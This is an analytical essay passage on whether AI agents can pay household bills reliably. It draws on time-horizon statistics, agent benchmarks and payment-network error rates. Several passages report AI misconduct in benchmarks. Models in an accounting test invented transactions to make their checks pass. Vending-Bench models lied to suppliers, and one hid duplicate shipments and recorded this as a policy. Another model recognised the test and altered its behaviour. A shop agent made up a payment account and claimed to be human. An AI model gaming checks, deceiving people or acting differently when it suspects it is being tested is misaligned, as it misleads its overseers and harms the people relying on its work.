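T50 then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours completes half of all 12-hour tasks and a quarter of all 24-hour tasks. Setting S(t) to 0.99 gives a 99% horizon of T50 × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about 1/70 of T50. For the 12-hour agent, that is about 10 minutes. Ord found that this curve fitted the early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. We would expect this curve if long tasks were chains of smaller ones and agents rarely recovered from a mistake.

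Gus Hamilton then tested whether the hazard rate really is constant, using a Weibull curve:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k).

When k is 1, this is Ord's curve. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, and when k is above 1, it rises. Hamilton found that k was usually about 0.6, and significantly below 1 for every model he fitted. That changed Ord's mind, as he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

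If two agents have the same 50% horizon and one has a falling hazard rate, that agent fails more often on short tasks because more of its risk comes at the beginning. Its 99% horizon is T50 × (ln(0.99)/ln(0.5))^(1/k). With k = 0.6, the 12-hour agent's 99% horizon is 37 seconds.

METR itself uses a log-logistic curve:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β).

Here β is the slope, which sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is T50 × (1/4)^(1/β), so Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of about 0.58. Its 99% horizon, T50 × (1/99)^(1/β), is then about 16 seconds.

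| Curve, for an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Error rate on a three-minute task | Wrong payments in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 52 min | 10 min | 0.29% | 9 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 37 s | 2.6% | 77 |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.58 | 1 h 6 min | 16 s | 4.0% | 120 |

A constant hazard rate looks too optimistic for Opus 4.6. It implies an 80% horizon of almost four hours, while METR's figure is just over one hour. METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data, and the most favourable roughly doubled the 80% horizon, still well short of four hours.

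Hamilton found that, of the other two curves, the log-logistic fits slightly better. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. He reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's, and that the data don't show which is right.

In the table, however, the Weibull has the longer 99% horizon, because k = 0.6 is a typical value across models, while the slope of 0.58 belongs to Opus 4.6. A Weibull curve that matches both of Opus 4.6's published horizons needs a k of about 0.47, and its 99% horizon is 6 seconds, compared with 16 for the log-logistic. But if Ord's twentyfold ratio applied to the 37-second figure, the log-logistic horizon would be about 12 minutes. The log-logistic result depends that much on which fit supplies the slope. Ord's conclusion that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain" seems right,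 and if anything his single ratio understates the uncertainty.

### Failures on very easy tasks

In a March 2026 note on its statistical methods, METR attributes much of this uncertainty to language models occasionally failing tasks that should be very easy. Under a steep log-logistic curve, success on very short tasks is almost certain, so even a few failures there make the curve fit much worse. The best fit is then a flatter curve, which has a longer 50% horizon and a shorter 80% horizon.

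METR demonstrated the effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes succeeded. The changed results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The new 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of about 0.9 and a 99% horizon of about four minutes, roughly 15 times the 16 seconds in the table.

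Failures on easy tasks are the main thing for a household to know about, because nearly all its bills are tasks of under 15 minutes, though these failures are mostly a nuisance to someone measuring how well agents handle long projects.

One of METR's alternative curves caps reliability by multiplying the log-logistic success rate by 0.995, so an agent fails at least one task in 200, however short the tasks are. METR based 0.995 loosely on research into how often people fail at trivial tasks, and says it didn't consider the number carefully. The curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about as well as the standard curve.

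If the agent's success rate has a ceiling of 99.5%, the household should expect at least 15 wrong payments in 3,000, even with a longer horizon. METR's data can't show whether such a ceiling exists or how high it is. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a failure rate of 0.5% takes 600 trials without a failure. The set includes 66 tasks of the shortest kind, so eight attempts at each would give only 528 trials, and repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent.

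Some failures on "easy" tasks may be failures on hard tasks whose listed lengths are too short. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. If a two-hour task is listed as taking 40 minutes, an agent that fails it looks less reliable on short tasks than it is. METR's rough correction for this raises 80% horizons by about 20%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase. The 16-second figure is therefore probably too short, by an unknown amount.

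Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for such short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Most bills probably fall in or near that range. If a 20-minute medical bill is harder for an agent than a three-minute electricity bill, the reason is more likely to be its contents than the time it takes.

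### Does the risk rise or fall during a task?

*Beyond pass@1* seems to contradict Hamilton. It concludes that reliability falls faster than linearly as tasks become longer and more complex. It tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, which take a person anywhere from five minutes or less to two hours or more. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two agent designs, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

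Qwen3 30B's success rate fell from 75.8% to 22.2% on tasks about four times as long, a larger drop than a constant hazard rate predicts. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts 53% on the longer tasks. Matching the observed 22.2% requires a k of about 1.2, which means a rising hazard rate. If "four times as long" meant the same thing here as in METR's data, Qwen3 would be a clear exception to Hamilton's finding.

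Task length may not mean the same thing in the conflicting results. *Beyond pass@1* separates human time from the number of actions an agent needs, and finds that the two can differ a great deal. The conflict mostly disappears when its software results are compared by human time. The average score fell from 0.90 on tasks of at most five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of at least two hours, which are at least 24 times as long. At a constant hazard rate, a success rate of 90% would fall to 8% or less over that range. The smaller fall, to 44%, corresponds to a k of at most 0.65, close to Hamilton's 0.6. This is only a rough check, because the score gives partial credit for finished subtasks, and complete successes probably fell faster.

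Even a real difference in k wouldn't show that agents get safer as they work. METR compares results across different tasks and doesn't measure when during a run the agent failed. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 20%. The agent completes 89.5% of one-minute tasks on average. If all tasks shared one constant hazard rate, it would complete 33% of ten-minute tasks, but it completes 51%, most of them from the easier half. The average hazard rate falls even though each task's own rate is constant. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

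METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that such mixing is common. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So METR's data could give a k below 1 even if the hazard rate rises within each run, as Mittal's falling accuracy per step suggests. *Beyond pass@1* also has some evidence of trouble late in runs, since the agent's use of its tools became disorganised partway through in up to 19% of runs by the strongest models.

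For a household, the document-processing results may matter more than the dispute over k. These tasks include merging records with different date formats and removing duplicates, which is closer to handling invoices than debugging software is. The average score hardly changed with length, from 0.74 on the shortest tasks to 0.71 on the longest. The models tested were well behind today's best, but the pattern still suggests that an agent can do almost as badly on a short document as on a long one. On long tasks, giving the agents a simple memory lowered the scores or left them unchanged for all ten models.

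### How long until one error in 28,500?

Suppose an agent gets 1% of a household's payments wrong today, which is close to the best models' rate of one failure in 80 in *Agent Money Benchmark*. A 90% chance of an error-free decade requires an error rate of 0.0035%, about 286 times lower. The three curves give estimates of how long that reduction would take if horizons keep growing.

If the hazard rate is constant, the error rate on a short task is almost exactly proportional to 1/T50, so cutting the error rate by a factor of 286 requires a horizon 286 times as long, which takes about 8 doublings. With the Weibull curve, the error rate is proportional to 1/T50^k. If k is 0.6, the horizon has to become 286^(1/0.6), or about 12,400, times as long, which takes about 14 doublings. The log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.58 also requires about 14 doublings.

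METR originally estimated, from data up to early 2025, that horizons doubled every seven months. Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months for the plot before the November update. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts the growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

| Doubling time | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
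| 3.6 months | 29 months | 49 months | 51 months |
| 4 months | 33 months | 54 months | 56 months |
| 7 months | 57 months | 95 months | 99 months |

Counting from December 2026, the fastest case reaches the target in spring 2029, and the Weibull case at the same pace reaches it in early 2031. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, each tenfold cut in errors takes 12 months with a constant hazard and 20 months with the Weibull model.

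These dates depend on the doubling time staying the same for years. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that it will lengthen in 2026 or 2027. It attributes some of the recent speed to companies putting a growing share of their computing budgets into reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a share they can't keep raising indefinitely. The measured doubling time is fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those human times could still put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

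A more doubtful assumption is that reliability on short tasks improves in step with ability on long ones. METR expects high-reliability horizons to follow a similar trend, because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. Hamilton's k has also hardly changed as models improved. But 80% is far below 99.9965%, and the Princeton study found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. If reliability has a ceiling of 99.5%, no number of doublings will be enough unless the ceiling also rises enough to cut failures by a factor of about 140.

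The Weibull estimate also implies that an agent starting with a 12-hour horizon would, after 14 doublings, have a horizon of more than 70 years of full-time human work. It seems unlikely that an agent would complete half of all 70-year projects before it could reliably pay bills. Developers would probably find a way to reduce simple mistakes long before then, either in the model or in the software around it. So the 49 months are more useful for showing how little longer horizons help with short tasks than for predicting when agents will be reliable enough.

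### Software tasks and household bills

These figures come mainly from software tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so we can't infer an error rate for payments from the curve for software.

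Figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that horizons can be far shorter on everyday work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these figures with METR-style horizons that he estimated from the models' scores on a general capability index. By his numbers, the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and the estimated 80% horizons for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long.

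Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks people give an agent at work may be impossible. If a fifth of them are, the agent can't have an 80% horizon, however good it is. But nearly every household bill can be paid. Paying them is also more repetitive than research, so Naam's ratios are probably too pessimistic for household bills.

Bills are harder than METR's tasks in other ways. METR's instructions give its human testers and agents everything they need, as one might for a new freelancer, but whether to pay a plumber may depend on a conversation the agent never heard. METR also found that even Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions, though this was on difficult tasks.

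An agent writing software can also often catch its own mistakes by running the code, seeing the error and trying again before it hands in the result. But if an agent making a payment enters a valid account number that belongs to the wrong person, the bank may accept the payment, and the agent may see only a confirmation that the money was sent.

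## Agents that kept accounts and ran a shop for months

A household's agent, unlike one in τ-bench, starts April with whatever it saved, paid and logged in March, including its mistakes. Several experiments have given agents this kind of recurring work, such as keeping a company's books or running a shop. Early agents often started well and then failed badly. The best current ones can complete a simulated year without failing that badly, but they still misremember prices and write bad decisions into their notes.

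### A year of one company's books

The New York company Penrose published AccountingBench in summer 2025. It tested whether models could close a real software company's books for each month of a year, which means making the company's records agree with outside evidence, such as bank statements and what customers owe. Each model started each month from its own books for the month before, and Penrose compared the balances with a human accountant's. Penrose sells accounting software, so it benefits if businesses conclude that a general-purpose model isn't enough.

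Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose's finding that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later in the year, the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Tammy Lee notes in *AI In Accounting* that some models couldn't close even one month.

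If each month had added a new 1% error in the same direction, the total after twelve months would have been about 12%. Errors in random directions would have partly cancelled out, leaving about 3.5%. A gap of more than 15% therefore suggests that the later months went worse than the first. This is only a rough check, because the balances changed over the year.

The models reached the later months by passing checks meant to catch such errors. According to Penrose's write-up, quoted in a Hacker News discussion on frontpage, the models sometimes invented transactions, or pulled in unrelated ones, to make the numbers add up, even though Penrose had explicitly told them not to. Accountants call such an entry a plug, and some human bookkeepers use them too. A plug makes the current month look right, but it leaves the original mistake in the books and adds a false entry that the next month's work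 builds on.

Public Accountant reports that the trouble often started when models recorded transactions before they understood the source data. The models then struggled to correct the transactions and eventually gave up. An agent that pays bills could make a similar mistake by marking an invoice as paid when it can't match a payment to it.

The models in AccountingBench are well over a year old. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) tested newer ones on 160 tasks at ten simulated companies. Each task starts from a fixed set of books, so a mistake in one can't affect another. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria, but no model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks (about four) in all eight attempts. The models could often find the right inputs and seldom had trouble with their tools. They failed by applying the wrong accounting logic or leaving correct intermediate results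 out of the final answer.

*FinBalance* (2026) found a similar weakness and suggests a partial remedy. The models turned documents into bookkeeping entries and then produced a balance sheet. DeepSeek Chat's balance sheets were exactly right 6.7% of the time, but 47.3% were right when an ordinary ledger program produced them from the same entries. The model had often made good entries and then added them up incorrectly. This is a reason for a household to have ordinary software keep the running totals and the list of paid bills, though a ledger program can't correct a wrong entry.

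### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, created a longer test called Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson introduced in a 2025 paper. An agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with.

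That model's shortest run shows how a collapse can happen. The agent assumed that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, and tried to stock the machine with goods it didn't have. When that failed, it misread the rules, concluded that the business had already failed, and decided to close it. The simulation had no way to close the business, so it kept charging the $2 daily fee, which the agent reported to the FBI as a crime. Each step made some sense given the one before, but the agent never checked whether the order had arrived. In Backlund and Petersson's tests, runs usually went wrong after a mistake about deliveries or orders, if they went wrong at all. The breakdowns weren't clearly related to when the model's working memory filled up.

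Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and gave agents better tools for notes and reminders. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the household's agent takes 3,000 steps a year, so the test is about the right length.

| Model | Average final balance | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 6 |
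| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 6 |

Andon Labs reports that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. The mid-year collapse therefore seems to have disappeared, at least among the best models. Results still vary between runs of the same model. The leaderboard lists a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,074 for GPT-6 Astra. A typical Opus 5 run lands about 19% above or below the model's average if these margins are standard deviations, or about 42% if they are standard errors over five runs.

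Newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in November 2026, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' results. Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test, and placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices. Its score may be a poor guide to how it would run a real business. A payment test could have the same problem if an agent is more careful when it suspects that the money isn't real.

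The bank balance is also a poor measure of payment errors. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra. Most of that gap presumably comes from choosing better products, prices and suppliers. An agent could pay several invoices twice and still make a good profit, whereas a household has no profit margin to cover such mistakes.

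In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs says that models misremember prices all the time. It counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or made the number up on purpose. All three models told such lies to suppliers. Grok 4.7 also hid duplicate shipments from suppliers and wrote this into its notes as a policy, so a single bad decision became an instruction for later ones.

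### Anthropic's shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude called Claudius run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first phase lasted about a month in early 2025, and Anthropic concluded that Claudius made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI's Operational Failures* reports that Claudius found suppliers well but repeatedly set the wrong prices. Claudius also told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up, and employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) adds that Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

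The invented Venmo account resembles the error a household should worry about most. An account number can look normal and still belong to nobody, or to a stranger, and every customer who is given it will send money to the wrong place.

In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, Claudius got newer models and better tools, including software for tracking customers and orders. The project expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic found that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Because the models and tools changed together, it is unclear from these results how much each contributed to the improvement.

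The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* notes that Claudius remained easy to manipulate. In a similar shop in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Some people who send fake invoices also try to trick a household's agent, though electricity companies don't.

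The newest experiment with real money is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money over 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with no sales and an average loss of $89. Its five losses ranged from $18 to $254. But most new businesses would lose money in their first three days, and the losses are weak evidence of whether the agents paid their own bills correctly.

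### Why one mistake leads to another

An early mistake can cause later ones by leaving wrong information in the records, so that an agent that does everything else correctly still gets the wrong result. It can also make the agent less accurate.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues separated these two effects in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and then named words from it turn by turn. The model had to look up each number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so failures come from mistakes in carrying out the steps. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

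Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at the same later turn. The model made more new errors when the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, and a text full of wrong sums usually continues with another wrong sum. Accuracy also fell somewhat with an error-free history, because the history was long.

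Larger models could carry out more turns, but size alone didn't remove self-conditioning. Reasoning removed it in Qwen3 models. When they worked through each turn before answering, they were about as accurate after a history full of errors as after a clean one. Leading agents now use reasoning models, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for a household than it would have been in 2024. But the test involved adding numbers, which is much simpler than handling a disputed medical bill, and an agent that reasons correctly from a wrong account number will still make a mistake.

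Wilson Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for a similar effect in more realistic work. He analysed about 7,000 runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using applications such as email, calendars and spreadsheets. For each task, he defined the usual tools as those used in more than half of the successful runs. He then compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, which rules out model ability and task difficulty as explanations for any difference.

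Successful runs stayed closer to the usual tools. After an unusual tool call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. The difference between successful and failed runs was negligible in the first half of a run and became clear only near the end. Lee concludes that agents drift off course gradually, and that a single early mistake doesn't explain the failures.

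The 22.7 points may overstate how much one unusual call causes the next. An agent that opens an unusual application will often have good reasons to use it several times in a row, and the effect was nearly as large in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7). Late in a run, agents that are already failing might also start trying unusual tools, so the unusual calls could be a result of failure rather than a cause. Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured feature of a run could affect both its tool use and its success, and proposes an experiment to test this.

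Even taken at face value, the effect fades quickly. If only the previous call matters, an unusual call raises the chance of another by 22.7 percentage points at the next call, 5.2 points (0.227²) at the second, and 1.2 points at the third. On average, it leads to only 0.29 more unusual calls. In a ten-step payment, most of this drift would end before the payment was complete.

Lee's conclusion seems to contradict *Locating Hidden Failures*, which attributes failures to single early mistakes that agents don't catch. But Lee recorded only which tools the agents used, not what they entered. An agent that types the wrong account number into the payment form uses the same tools as one that types the right number. His results are therefore evidence against early wrong tool choices as the cause of failures, but they don't rule out early wrong details, which were the most common kind of agent error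 when Yao and colleagues examined GPT-4o's failures.

### A wrongly saved account number

An agent that starts each payment afresh from trusted records can still make mistakes, and over ten years they add up, but a mistake in March doesn't make April's payment more likely to go wrong. If the agent relies on its own notes, a mistake can also carry over into later payments. Whether this happens depends on who has checked the records, so clearing the agent's memory between payments doesn't help if it then reads the account number from an address book it filled in itself.

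In the earlier example, the agent saved the water company's account number wrongly in March, so its payments go to a stranger. If the bill is $60 a month, the company asks for $120 in April because it hasn't received March's money. An agent that trusts its own log will see that it paid in March, assume that the company sent the bill before the payment arrived, and send another $60. By the end of June, it has sent $240 to the stranger, and the household still owes the water company $240.

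An agent that pays the full amount on each bill does worse. It sends $120 in April, $180 in May and $240 in June to the same wrong account. With March's $60, that makes $600. The agent read every bill correctly, but trying to clear the debt more than doubled the money it sent to the stranger.

The cost of the mistake depends on how soon someone finds it. If the chance of finding it after each wrong payment is q, the average number of wrong payments is 1/q. The first agent sends an average of $60/q to the wrong account. The second agent's payments grow by $60 each month, so n payments total $60 × n(n + 1)/2, and the average total is $60/q².

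| Chance of finding the mistake after each payment | Average wrong payments | Chance it lasts beyond six payments | Average sent if the agent pays only the new charge | Average sent if it also pays the arrears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.6% | $120 | $240 |
| 25% | 4 | 18% | $240 | $960 |
| 10% | 10 | 53% | $600 | $6,000 |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because the water company's letters will become harder to ignore. The figures also leave out late fees and any money the bank recovers. But halving the chance of discovery doubles the first agent's loss and quadruples the second's, so a household that never sees its reminders takes a much larger risk than one that does.

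A wrong rule can affect more payees than a wrong number. If, after one harmless letter, the agent notes as a shortcut that it can ignore reminders from companies it has already paid, that rule applies to all 25 payees. It causes no wrong payments by itself, but it lowers the chance of discovering any that occur. Grok 4.7's policy on duplicate shipments was this kind of rule because it applied to every later shipment.

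Saving account numbers can still lead to fewer wrong payments than copying them from each invoice. Suppose the agent saves details for 25 payees at the start and two new or changed accounts a year after that, which makes 45 in ten years. If it gets 0.1% of them wrong and each mistake misdirects four payments, the household should expect 0.18 misdirected payments over the decade. If the agent instead copies the number from an invoice for each of 3,000 payments, with the same error rate, the household should expect three. Saving the numbers is better on average unless each mistake misdirects more than about 67 payments, or five and a half years of monthly bills.

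The errors are much more concentrated, though. About 4% of households would have a wrongly saved number at some point, and a few of them would lose a lot of money. But the saved numbers are easy to check, because a person who compares each new one with a bill from the payee has only 45 to look at in ten years.

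## How often people and payment networks get payments wrong

People also mistype account numbers, forget bills and pay twice. Whether three wrong payments in ten years is a good record for an agent depends on whether the household would have made one or thirty without it. A fair rate for comparison is hard to find because banks count returned payments, card companies count complaints, and researchers who study typing count fields filled in incorrectly.

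### What the ACH network counts

The Automated Clearing House (ACH) is the American network that moves salaries, bill payments and other transfers between banks. It carried 35.2 billion payments worth $93 trillion in 2025, according to *2025 ACH Network Volume and Value* (2026) by Nacha, the association that writes the network's rules. Another 6.9 billion ACH payments never reached the network, mostly because the payer and the payee used the same bank (Digital Transactions, 2026).

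An ACH payment can be a credit or a debit. In a credit, the payer's bank sends the money, as when an employer pays wages. In a debit, the payee's bank collects it, as when an electricity company takes the monthly bill from a customer's account. The 2025 total consisted of 15.6 billion credits and 19.6 billion debits.

If the receiving bank can't complete a payment, it sends the payment back with a reason code. EPCOR's *ACH Quick Reference Guide for Corporate Users* (2026) lists the common ones. R01 means there wasn't enough money in the account, R02 means the account has closed, R03 means the account number doesn't match an open account, and R04 means the number can't be valid. R24 marks a duplicate. The bank usually has until the start of the second banking day after settlement to return a payment, but it has 60 days if a consumer reports that a debit was unauthorised or for the wrong amount.

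Nacha's three levels for these returns are still 0.5%, 3% and 15%, according to its *How to Calculate Unauthorized Return Rate Threshold* (2025). Each is a share of the debits that one company sent over the previous 60 days or two calendar months. *NACHA's Rule Change*, a summary of the 2015 rule that introduced the current levels, compares them with the network's averages for 2013.

| Returned debits | Nacha's level for one company | Network average, 2013 | Returns in 3,000 debits at the 2013 average |
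|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | 0.5% | 0.03% | 1 |
| Closed, missing or invalid account | 3% | 0.33% | 10 |
| All reasons | 15% | 1.42% | 43 |

Nacha's return levels are far too high to use as targets for an agent. Nacha set them at nine or more times the average so that it could identify the worst companies without bothering the rest. At the 3% level, a household would have 90 returned payments in ten years.

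Only the 0.5% level is a real limit. Above 3% or 15%, Nacha may look into a company's practices, but the company hasn't necessarily broken a rule. If a company exceeds 0.5%, its bank has to bring the rate down within 30 days of a request from Nacha and keep it down for another 180 days. Nacha doesn't prescribe how the bank should do this (Jeffcoat, 2026, *Is There an Industry Standard for Reviewing Unauthorized Return Rates?*), and sometimes even suspending the company doesn't lower the rate quickly. Suppose 0.6% of a company's debits came back as unauthorised in each of the last two months. If the company sends no debits for a month, the older month drops out of the calculation, but the rate stays at 0.6% because the remaining month had the same rate.

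All three levels apply only to debits. If a household's agent tells the bank to send money to a plumber, that is a credit, so it doesn't count towards any of them.

### Wrong accounts, empty accounts and fraud

Most of the 43 returns in the table don't involve a mistake about whom to pay or how much. Excluding unauthorised debits and bad account details leaves 32 of them, or 1.06% of debits. Armantier, Braun and colleagues (2010), in *A Method for Improving the Benchmarks Used to Monitor ACH Returns*, found that a lack of money was the main reason for returns in 2006, when close to 2% of consumer debits came back. The household would still count the unpaid bill as an error, but entering the payment details more carefully wouldn't have prevented it. An agent might prevent it by checking the balance a few days earlier and warning someone.

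The ten returns for bad account details are closer to the errors an agent could make. They include returns caused by typing errors at sign-up and by accounts that customers closed without telling the company. A household that pays the same 25 payees for years should have fewer than ten, because the average also covers new customers and one-off payments.

Unauthorised returns include both fraud and ordinary mistakes. A criminal who has stolen an account number can cause one, and so can a company that takes $150 instead of $15. Nacha's list of unauthorised return codes now includes R11, which wasn't on the 2015 list and covers debits that the customer authorised but that broke the agreed terms. Nacha's current list has six codes and EPCOR's has ten, so a company's unauthorised rate depends partly on which list it uses.

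More important for a household, returns don't include payments that go through to the wrong account. EPCOR notes that a receiving bank may rely on the account number without checking that the name matches. A payment to a stranger's valid account can therefore count as a success. Returns also leave out unpaid bills and wrong amounts that nobody noticed.

Return rates can therefore overstate or understate the household's error rate. Bad account details and unauthorised debits together came to 0.36% in 2013, or about 11 returns in 3,000 debits. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% would make three errors in 3,000 payments. These counts can't be used to compare the agent's reliability with the network's, because the agent's errors include misdirected and missed payments, which ACH doesn't count, and the network's 11 returns include debits returned because customers had changed banks.

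Newer figures don't show whether these errors have become rarer. Nacha's *Request for Comment/Request for Information* (2026) attributes about 35% of all returns to eight codes, including those for closed, missing and invalid accounts. In 2013, those three reasons made up 23% of returned debits. But the eight codes also cover stopped payments, frozen accounts and duplicates. Their share would also rise if fewer payments failed for lack of funds, even if nobody made more mistakes.

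Returns can go wrong too. According to the same document, banks rejected more than 337,000 returns in 2025, worth $634.5 million, for reasons such as lateness, misrouting or data errors. That is about one rejected return for every 104,000 payments on the network. If 1.42% of debits still come back, roughly one in 800 returned debits is rejected, so fixing a failed payment may be about as error-prone as an agent that gets 99.9% of payments right.

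Return rates also vary widely between companies. Armantier and colleagues matched about 90% of the returns in their Federal Reserve data to the original debits, and found that a minority of the companies and banks sending debits caused most of the returns. Bank size made little difference. They also found that when ACH opened to one-off telephone and internet payments in the early 2000s, return rates for these payments were high at first, then fell by factors of four and eight in two years as banks tightened their controls. Error rates for agent payments might fall in the same way, in which case the first year's rate would be a bad guide to the next nine.

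### Disputes and misdirected transfers

Card disputes are another possible measure of how often payments go wrong. Datos Insights, a research firm, estimated for Mastercard that cardholders would dispute about 261 million purchases worldwide in 2025. Cardholders make more than 600 billion purchases a year, so they dispute fewer than one in 2,000. At that rate, a household would dispute one or two of its 3,000 payments.

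But not every dispute involves a payment error. The card may have been charged correctly for shoes that never arrived, or the customer may have forgotten buying them. People also let small overcharges go because the money isn't worth the time it takes to complain. Refunds under the UK's Direct Debit scheme, in which companies collect bills from customers' accounts, have a similar limitation, since they show how often customers complained and won but leave out wrong bills that nobody noticed.

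Misdirected transfers are the closest equivalent to an agent using the wrong account number, and a simple check seems to prevent many of them. Before the money leaves, the payer's bank asks the recipient's bank whether the name matches the account number. The largest British banks introduced this check, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar one since October 2025. SurePay, which developed the Dutch version, reports that misdirected payments fell by 67% after banks adopted its check.

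SurePay sells the check, so it has an interest in reporting a large reduction. We also can't tell from the percentage how common misdirected payments were before the check. Still, if three of an agent's payments would otherwise go to strangers, a 67% reduction would leave about one. The check wouldn't catch a duplicate payment or a wrong amount, because the name would still match.

### How often people mistype

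In *Preventing Human Error* (2011), Kimberly Barchard and Larry Pace tested ways of catching typing errors. They randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three methods, and each student entered 30 sheets of data. One group typed everything once, another typed it once and then compared the screen with the paper, and a third typed everything twice and the computer flagged any differences.

The students who checked by eye made about 30 times as many errors as those who typed everything twice, and didn't do significantly better than those who never checked. Only 0.06% of the errors were blanks or values outside the allowed range. The rest looked like normal data, as an $18 gas bill entered as $81 would. Reading a payment over before pressing "send" may therefore catch fewer errors than people think.

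The best source for an error rate per entry is a 2023 meta-analysis of clinical research by Maryam Garza and colleagues. They found that people got 0.29% of fields wrong when they typed data once and 0.14% when they typed it twice. That is a much smaller improvement than in Barchard and Pace's experiment. The meta-analysis compares different studies, though, and researchers may have saved double entry for data that was harder to read.

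A person who types the payee, account number and amount for each payment fills in three fields. At an error rate of 0.29% per field, 0.87% of payments would contain an error, or 26 in 3,000. If the bank has saved the payee's details and the person types only the amount, about nine in 3,000 would contain an error. Some of these errors would never become wrong payments, because the bank would reject an impossible account number or the person would notice the mistake in time.

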